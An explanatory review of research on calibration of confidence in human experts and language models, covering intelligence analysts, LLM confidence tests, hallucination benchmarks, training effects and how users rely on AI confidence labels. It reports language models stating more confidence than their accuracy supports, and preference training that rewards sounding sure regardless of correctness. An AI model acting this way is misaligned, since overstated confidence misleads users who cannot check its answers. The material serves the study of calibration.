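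The gap between experts' confidence and their accuracy can be large. In a long-running survey that Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported in 2013, American finance executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the coming year. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Also in 2013, Meyer and colleagues reported that 118 physicians correctly diagnosed 55% of the easier written cases and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence on a ten-point scale was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones.

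As Kelly and Mandel point out, the well-calibrated groups all get timely feedback. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% knows the outcome a day later. A bridge player who estimates the chance of making a contract finds out within minutes. In both cases the result is hard to dispute, and they soon have hundreds of results, enough to check whether the events they rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

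Physicians and executives rarely get feedback like this. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, note that physicians whose patients recover are unlikely to question their forecasts. An executive who predicts annual market returns gets only one result a year, so she would need decades to learn whether her 80% confidence is justified.

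Political experts also wait a long time for results, and people can dispute those results. For a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. According to Mandel and Barnes, the experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best experts did far worse than the better statistical models. The experts were overconfident, and experience made no difference to their accuracy. Good calibration is possible in this field, however, since volunteers in the later Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that scored its participants, were overconfident by only about three percentage points.

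### Real forecasts by intelligence analysts

Most research on calibration uses questions that researchers wrote for the purpose. Mandel and Barnes instead used 1,514 forecasts from reports that a strategic intelligence unit had produced between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened.

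In 94% of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would score 0.240, which is the uncertainty. The analysts lowered this by 0.182, or 76%, by giving higher probabilities to the events that happened. Miscalibration added only 0.016. The square root of that, 12.7%, is roughly how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies.

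Tetlock's experts did worse on both measures. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and were about 17% away from perfect calibration.

The analysts also erred in the opposite direction, by being underconfident. The correction that best fitted their forecasts raised the stated odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of three to one, and 3 to the power of 2.2 is about 11, so the corrected forecast is eleven to one, or 92%. The correction reduced the average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7% to 4.2%. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested it on the same forecasts, so it would probably help somewhat less with new ones. A simpler version that used only the unit's own scale worked almost as well, but it turned every 90% forecast into a certainty, which seems dangerous to present to a minister.

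The results don't depend much on which forecasts the researchers left out. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and about 16% of all forecasts used words like "could" or "might" without a number. Giving these cases intermediate values raised the Brier score to 0.090 and 0.097 respectively. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

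Intelligence analysts may not be much better forecasters than Tetlock's experts. Analysts decide what to put in a report and can leave out questions on which they have no view, whereas Tetlock's experts answered the questions he gave them. Some of the analysts' forecasts were probably quite safe. According to an account of the research in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, it is also difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.

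The view that calibration comes from feedback doesn't easily explain the analysts' results. Kelly and Mandel say that intelligence analysts don't receive timely or comprehensive feedback, if they receive any. Caution may explain part of the result, since the analysts were more underconfident when the forecast mattered more to policy-makers, and analysts get blamed for wrong forecasts that sounded certain. But caution can only lower confidence, so it can't explain why the analysts were so good at telling which events would happen. Senior analysts were better at this than junior ones.

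A profession's calibration can also vary with the kind of question. Kelly and Mandel asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about the populations of cities. At first, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges they were 90% sure of, which were too narrow, and underconfident about true-or-false statements, which they judged correctly more often than they expected.

### Eleven language models

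Michael and colleagues gave the same kind of test to eleven language models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models answered questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but results differed greatly between the six sets of questions. The averages below come from the study's figures for individual models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
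|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension from the SAT, an American college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Life expectancy | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| Logic problems from the LSAT | 59% | 84% | +25 |

(Weighting these averages by the number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is again nine points.)

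The researchers made about half of the supplied answers false, so "accuracy" here means the share of those answers that were true. A model that could spot the false ones would average about 52% confidence. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it accepted nearly all of them.

GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic problems with an average confidence of 86%, while o3 solved 97% with an average confidence of 82%. A user who chose which model to believe by stated confidence alone would have slightly preferred GPT-4o, even though it was far less accurate.

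Michael and colleagues wrote their own life-expectancy questions so that they could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess. For example, a guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years of the truth, while a guess about a 25-year-old is very unlikely to be within one year.

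The models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year, averaging 34.2% confidence when the actual probability of success was 9.6%, and underconfident when it had to be within 20 years, averaging 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. On a straight line between these points, confidence would rise by only 0.56 points for each point of actual probability, and the two would match at about 66%.

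Five of the models are "reasoning" models, which their developers market as working through a problem before answering, and six are ordinary chat models. Both kinds guessed about equally well on the life-expectancy questions, with average probabilities of success of 54.2% and 52.8%. The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%. They differed much more in how well they judged those guesses:

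| Life-expectancy questions | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, is the extreme case. Its overconfidence rose by almost ten points for every ten-point increase in difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

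Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models still had lower calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model, so memorisation can't explain the whole difference.

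The advantage of reasoning models doesn't hold on every task. The same two Claude models solved fewer than half of the logic problems, but their average confidence was above 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, solved 97% and was well calibrated.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

People are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. Difficulty directly affects accuracy, but confidence is only a rough estimate of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty.

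This can happen without any bias towards high confidence. Suppose half of the questions on a test are easy and the adviser gets 90% of those right. The other half are hard and the adviser gets 50% right. The adviser correctly judges whether a question is easy or hard three times in four.

When a question seems easy, there is a 75% chance that it is, so the adviser should state a confidence of

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

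and by the same reasoning 60% when a question seems hard. This adviser is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers given at 80% are right, and 60% of those given at 60%.

Suppose a researcher who knows which questions are easy now sorts the answers by difficulty. The adviser stated 80% confidence on three quarters of the easy questions and 60% on the rest, so its confidence on them averages 75%, while its accuracy is 90%. On the hard questions, its confidence averages 65% and its accuracy is 50%. The adviser looks underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones, even though it is well calibrated overall.

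So overconfidence on a hard test doesn't necessarily mean that an adviser is overconfident in general. The nine-point average for the eleven models depends partly on which tests Michael and colleagues chose, and it would have been smaller with more reading comprehension and fewer logic problems.

The life-expectancy results are more damaging. The adviser in the example couldn't see how hard a question was, but the models were given whether a guess had to be within one year or within 20. A well-calibrated model's stated confidence would therefore have matched its accuracy, on average, at each level. A model that states 34% when the actual probability is about 10% is failing to use the information it was given.

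Noise also does not easily explain why the intelligence analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easier ones. Mandel and Barnes suggest that difficulty made the analysts more cautious. If so, people can overcorrect for difficulty when they expect to be held accountable for their mistakes.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

A well-calibrated model would give an answer the same probability whoever proposed it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models. The researchers put each of the four options from multiple-choice questions into the conversation, sometimes as the model's earlier reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Then they asked the model how likely the option was to be right.

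The models gave the same option a higher probability when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared as the user's answer. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the model stated a percentage, 27 when it chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", and 16 when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the word "true". For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points. The probabilities for the four options should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 135% and 243% for the user's answers and between 198% and 315% for the model's own, depending on the method.

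The researchers had presented these answers as the models' own, including options the models would not have chosen. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to answers attributed to them, which may differ from how they judge answers they actually produced. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar effect on mathematics problems and other open questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think that having given an answer serves as evidence that it was a confident one. Language models often agree too readily with users, but that tendency alone would have raised their confidence in the user's answers instead. The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user before asking for a probability. This lowered calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average in the main test, without further training. But it works by lowering confidence, so it might worsen calibration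 on questions where a model is already underconfident, like the reading comprehension questions in the tests by Michael and colleagues.

### Errors and abstention in the newest models

Published tests of models from late 2026 mostly measure how often the models answer wrongly and how often they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, published in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures both. For the previous version, Artificial Analysis drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The new version drops questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

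Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In an earlier edition of the page, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all questions. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, the newsletter writer karozieminski reported rates from the same company's test in April 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The questions have changed since then, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one between Google's models, from 50% to 11% or less.

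A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. Fable 5.1 answered the most correctly, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable.

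Anthropic's own tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, show a similar tendency to answer. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had got 41% right. These figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's presentation of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview.

OpenAI tests its models for factual errors using conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use. The test may also favor the new model because it uses conversations on which an older model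 failed. A new model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it made just as many errors overall. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but does not say on which measure.

These tests show whether a model withholds an answer when it is likely to be wrong, and the newest models differ greatly on this. The tests don't require models to state probabilities, so they can't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

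### Grading that rewards guessing

What developers reward may partly explain these differences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Two widely used tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. WildBench grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale and gives partial credit for uncertainty, but its rubric tends to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with small made-up details.

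Under such grading, a model scores best if it always guesses rather than answering "I don't know". Random guessing on 100 questions with four options each earns about 25 points, while answering "I don't know" to all of them earns none. A developer who picks the model version with the best test results will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions of the test. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

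p − c × (1 − p)

points from answering. This is more than zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test must therefore set t = c / (1 + c), which gives

c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but by its own formula that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. The threshold was 50% in the paid film questions of Marcoccia and colleagues, and it is also 50% in Artificial Analysis's net score.

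Which model is better can depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but probably not for someone asking about the dose of a medicine.

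Kalai and colleagues would like the penalty to reflect the harm errors cause, but consider this impractical because that harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Stating a threshold avoids this problem because the model only has to judge whether its answer meets it. They also want established tests to adopt the penalty, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. If only a separate hallucination test were added, all the other tests would still reward guesses.

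The instructions matter because a model can't apply a threshold it hasn't been given. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, applies a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, but doesn't include this in the products' instructions. This is a fair way to measure how the products behave as sold. But a product that answers at 60% confidence loses points on average, even if its confidence estimate is exactly right, so a bad score doesn't show bad calibration.

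Penalizing wrong answers also reveals less about a model's confidence than asking it for a probability would. If the penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, a model that is always either 85% or 99% sure will answer every question, and so will a model that can't tell those two cases apart.

### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This training penalises the model more when it gave less probability to the word that actually came next, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next. The resulting "base" model's probabilities are often well calibrated.

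Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and on people's preferences. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer an assured reply to a hesitant one and can't check which is correct, the reward model will learn to score assured replies higher, and the assistant will learn to sound sure whether it is right or wrong. Michael and colleagues offer this as a possible cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Leng and colleagues found reward models often gave confident replies higher scores, regardless of whether they were correct.

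Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of their six models on general-knowledge exam questions, using the probabilities the models gave to each answer option. On average, training a base model into an assistant raised accuracy by 3.7 points but calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The effect varied greatly with model size. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma 3 model, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama 3.1 model.

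This comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from people's preferences, because the assistant versions also differ from the base versions in the example replies they learned from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite another explanation, by Xiao and colleagues, that could apply even if people didn't prefer confident replies. In their account, training a model towards the single reply people like best makes it give less and less probability to alternatives, including some that may be right.

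### Training with a scoring rule

If later training spoils calibration because it rewards the wrong thing, a different reward might restore it. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, an adviser gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

The Brier score alone would be a poor reward for a model that also chooses the answer, because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. A model could therefore do very well by answering "banana" to every question with 0% confidence.

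Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by also rewarding the right answer. The model states an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. It is then

p − p × (1 − p) = p²

which increases with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly.

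They trained a small open model in this way on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to answer correctly. The two versions were almost equally accurate. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that had not appeared in training, but by less, and the calibration error there was often still large.

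The method requires many questions whose answers a computer can check. Developers have plenty of these for mathematics and factual questions, but few for advice on a business plan or a difficult diagnosis, where the outcome may come years later or depend on what people did with the advice. A model trained on checkable questions could still be overconfident about a diagnosis, just as the intelligence analysts' calibration changed with the kind of question they answered.

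## Why does a confident answer persuade, and does honest confidence help?

People mostly seek advice on questions they can't answer well themselves, so they find it hard to judge the advice by its content. They also go by how sure the adviser seems. Under this rule of thumb, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic, people assume that a more confident adviser is more accurate. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people use it especially when they have no clear information about accuracy. Someone asking a chatbot a new question usually lacks that information.

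### When confidence is good evidence

The rule works well if advisers pay for being confidently wrong. Suppose a consultant's clients follow her advice only when she claims to be certain. She gains 1 point each time a client follows her, and loses 10 points of reputation each time a client discovers that she was wrong. If her advice has probability p of being right, and clients discover a share d of her errors, claiming certainty earns her on average

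1 − 10 × d × (1 − p)

points. When clients discover every error, this is positive only if p is above 90%, so a client who hears her claim certainty learns that her advice is very probably right. When clients discover half of the errors, the threshold falls to 80%, and when they discover one in five it falls to 50%. When they discover only one in ten, she gains by claiming certainty about everything, and her confidence tells them nothing.

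Chatbot users are often close to that last case because they may never find out that an answer was wrong, just as nobody told the participants in the film experiments. A developer can lose customers over wrong answers, but only if someone notices them, and training on people's preferences may directly reward a confident tone. When people do discover errors, they can correct their first impression, as they do with a confident witness whose mistakes emerge in court.

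### Speed, fluency and the company behind the chatbot

People also infer confidence from cues that aren't meant to express it. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, describes seven experiments in which participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and rated how confident each one was. Participants thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly or seemed to find the question easy, even when that impression was unjustified, according to *The Confidence Trap*, a HotHardware news report with comments from Colombatto.

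Between people, speed is a reasonable cue to how sure someone is, because a person who hesitates is often unsure. But a chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware and on how the developer built it. A fast answer may even be a sign of worse calibration, since the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions than chat models that answer straight away.

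Participants also thought that AI systems were more confident than people who behaved in exactly the same way. The effect appeared for visual judgements and general knowledge, and was weaker for recognising emotions. A further experiment traced the effect to what participants already believed about each agent's abilities. Inferring confidence from ability is sensible if those beliefs are right, since a more able agent has more reason to be sure. But it means that an AI system can seem confident before it has given any sign of confidence. Colombatto and Fleming measured how confident the agents seemed, but not whether people would follow them.

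Fluency can also make a statement more persuasive. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. Language models write their wrong answers as smoothly as their right ones, so fluency does not help readers tell them apart.

A chatbot on an airline's or a hospital's website also gains credibility from the organisation's reputation. As with the consultant, that reputation is worth something if the organisation has to pay for errors, which it sometimes does. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was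 elsewhere on the website. American regulators have also penalised companies for overclaiming, including one that had to pay $193,000 for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

But few customers will take a wrong answer to a tribunal, so most errors probably cost the organisation nothing. Blanchard and colleagues found hardly any studies of how people treat advice from such chatbots in real use. It is still unknown whether a familiar name makes people check less than they would with a search engine. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that companies that warn customers about errors often advertise the same system as reliable, which may cancel the warning.

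### What users believe and what the model's probabilities show

Researchers can measure the probability that a language model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, or to the word "true" when they ask it whether its own short answer is correct. Users normally see only an answer with an explanation, so they have to judge from the text how much to believe it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost before it reaches the user. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models are now old, but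 the method would work with any model whose probabilities researchers can read.

The table compares users' estimates with the models' own probabilities. Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The "matched wording" rows come from a later step in the study.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
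|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error** | | | |
| Model's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the exam questions, users mostly erred by trusting the models too much. This is probably partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, to cover every level of confidence. The small GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those that participants saw. A user who expected its usual accuracy would have been about 22 points too confident without misreading anything.

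That doesn't explain why users were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't depend on their average confidence. The models' probabilities separated the two fairly well, but users who read the explanations did little better than chance. The models had useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations they showed to 179 people. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". The explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, leaving only a nine-word statement of the answer and the confidence. People's estimates closely followed the stated confidence, so they do understand verbal expressions of doubt.

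They also believed longer explanations more. Yet discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set the length by instructing the model, so it did not indicate whether the answer was right. A long, detailed explanation from a human adviser may show that the adviser knows the subject, but a language model can produce one about anything.

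Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their second experiment to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's probability. The wording in that experiment had been unrelated to the probability, so they kept only the estimates from cases where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to a probability of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. As the table shows, users' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models.

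The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.20 and discrimination was 0.65, still better than the 0.26 and 0.59 with ordinary explanations. The researchers found the same pattern in a further experiment, with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone.

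However, matched wording did not help people give better answers. They could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. After each exam question, participants chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

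This probably understates the value of honest wording, because participants had to pick one of the options. Outside the study, a person who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up, ask someone else or leave the question open. Honest wording might also bring back some of the "I don't know" answers that nearly vanished in the film experiments, though nobody tested this in those experiments or in this study.

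### Confidence labels that fit and labels that mislead

Fregosi and colleagues tested how confidence labels affect people's answers. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice came from a scripted "AI" that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence on a wrong answer or low confidence on a right one, and the other five were labelled medium.

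Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched its correctness, but by only 2 when the label was misleading. People accepted more wrong advice when it was labelled high-confidence. When correct advice was labelled low-confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

Fregosi and colleagues describe this as the benefit of calibration, but their comparison is narrower. They sorted individual answers by whether the label was confident on a right answer or hesitant on a wrong one, although even a perfectly calibrated adviser is sometimes confident and wrong. Since people follow confident advice more than hesitant advice, participants were almost bound to do better when the label matched the answer. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the result. The experiment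 shows that people act on confidence labels, so a misleading label can harm their decisions.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. Advice labeled high-confidence averaged 2.48, and advice labeled low-confidence averaged 1.87. The difference between advice with a fitting label (2.21) and advice with a misleading one (2.09) was smaller, so the ratings depended more on how confident the advice sounded than on whether the label was appropriate. This gives developers who rely on user ratings a reason to make their systems sound confident.

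### Telling people that an AI is overconfident

An adviser's confidence can also be consistently too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered in the usual two steps, and the AI gave a confidence percentage with its advice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

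In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. In the second, another 126 first read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then practised with feedback on each photograph and on overall accuracy. Everyone then judged 30 photographs without feedback. The researchers call the rate of following wrong advice "misuse" and the rate of refusing right advice "disuse".

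| | Underconfident AI | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told** | | | |
| Recognised the miscalibration | 29% | – | 26% |
| Misuse | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Disuse | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **Told, with feedback** | | | |
| Recognised the miscalibration | 76% | – | 74% |
| Misuse | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse | 80% | 73% | 80% |
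| Gain in accuracy from advice (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without help, most people failed to notice a ten-point error in either direction, and so lost about 40% of the benefit of the advice. This is unsurprising, since they had seen only ten photographs and had not been told the answers.

The second experiment is more discouraging. Accuracy barely improved, even though most participants now knew in which direction the AI's confidence was off and could in principle have corrected for it. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but refused right advice more often, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

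Li and colleagues explain this by a loss of trust. When people learned that the AI's confidence was wrong in either direction, they also trusted its answers less, although its accuracy was the same in all groups. They took its poor confidence estimates as a sign that it knew less about cities. The wording of the notice may also have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. This explanation is weaker, because the notice about underconfidence used an equally large gap and didn't make people follow the underconfident AI much more.

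So it seems better to correct the percentage before people see it than to ask them to correct it themselves. Performance feedback over hundreds of cases might teach people to make the correction, but this experiment was too short to show that.

### Explanations and warnings

An explanation can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, each with one panel of a pattern missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer and their confidence at each stage.

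| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. The rise in confidence was small and was measured in a small group. Participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have improved their accuracy much more by copying its answers.

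Cohen and colleagues then compared kinds of support among 100 people, with an AI that was right on 60% of the puzzles. Showing its answer alone, or adding an explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option, made no significant difference. People who saw the probabilities did best, at 60.5%. But the researchers calculated that a computer would have scored 69.5% by automatically taking the AI's answer when its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards on the same answers, so it may overstate the benefit, but it suggests that people overlook useful information even when it is on the screen.

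Their third study had the opposite result for explanations. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right 60% of the time on the chosen questions. They scored 48.5% with only the AI's answer, 47.0% with its probabilities, and 72.5% with its written explanation. Explanations helped them accept more of the right answers (89%, up from 63%) and replace more of the wrong answers with the right one (48%, up from 28%).

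With only 20 people in each group, the size of that gain is uncertain, but the contrast between tasks makes sense. Explanations seem to help when they make an error easier to see. A reader can check a verbal argument about a logic question step by step, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and people may accept it because it sounds plausible.

Sources may help in the same way, because readers can check them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

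A general warning doesn't tell the reader which claims to check. Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues review another experiment, in which information about the weaknesses of AI lowered people's general trust in it, but specific false statements from an AI influenced them as much as before.

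In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three stronger measures with 400 people who worked on LSAT questions and estimated quantities in pictures. The first was a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, the second highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

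These measures mostly made people less willing to accept advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. People then get fewer answers right when the adviser is good, as in the 100 disagreements.

More specific warnings seem to work better so far. Cabrera and colleagues told people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. They found that these people noticed more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately in three different tasks.

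### The case for overstating confidence

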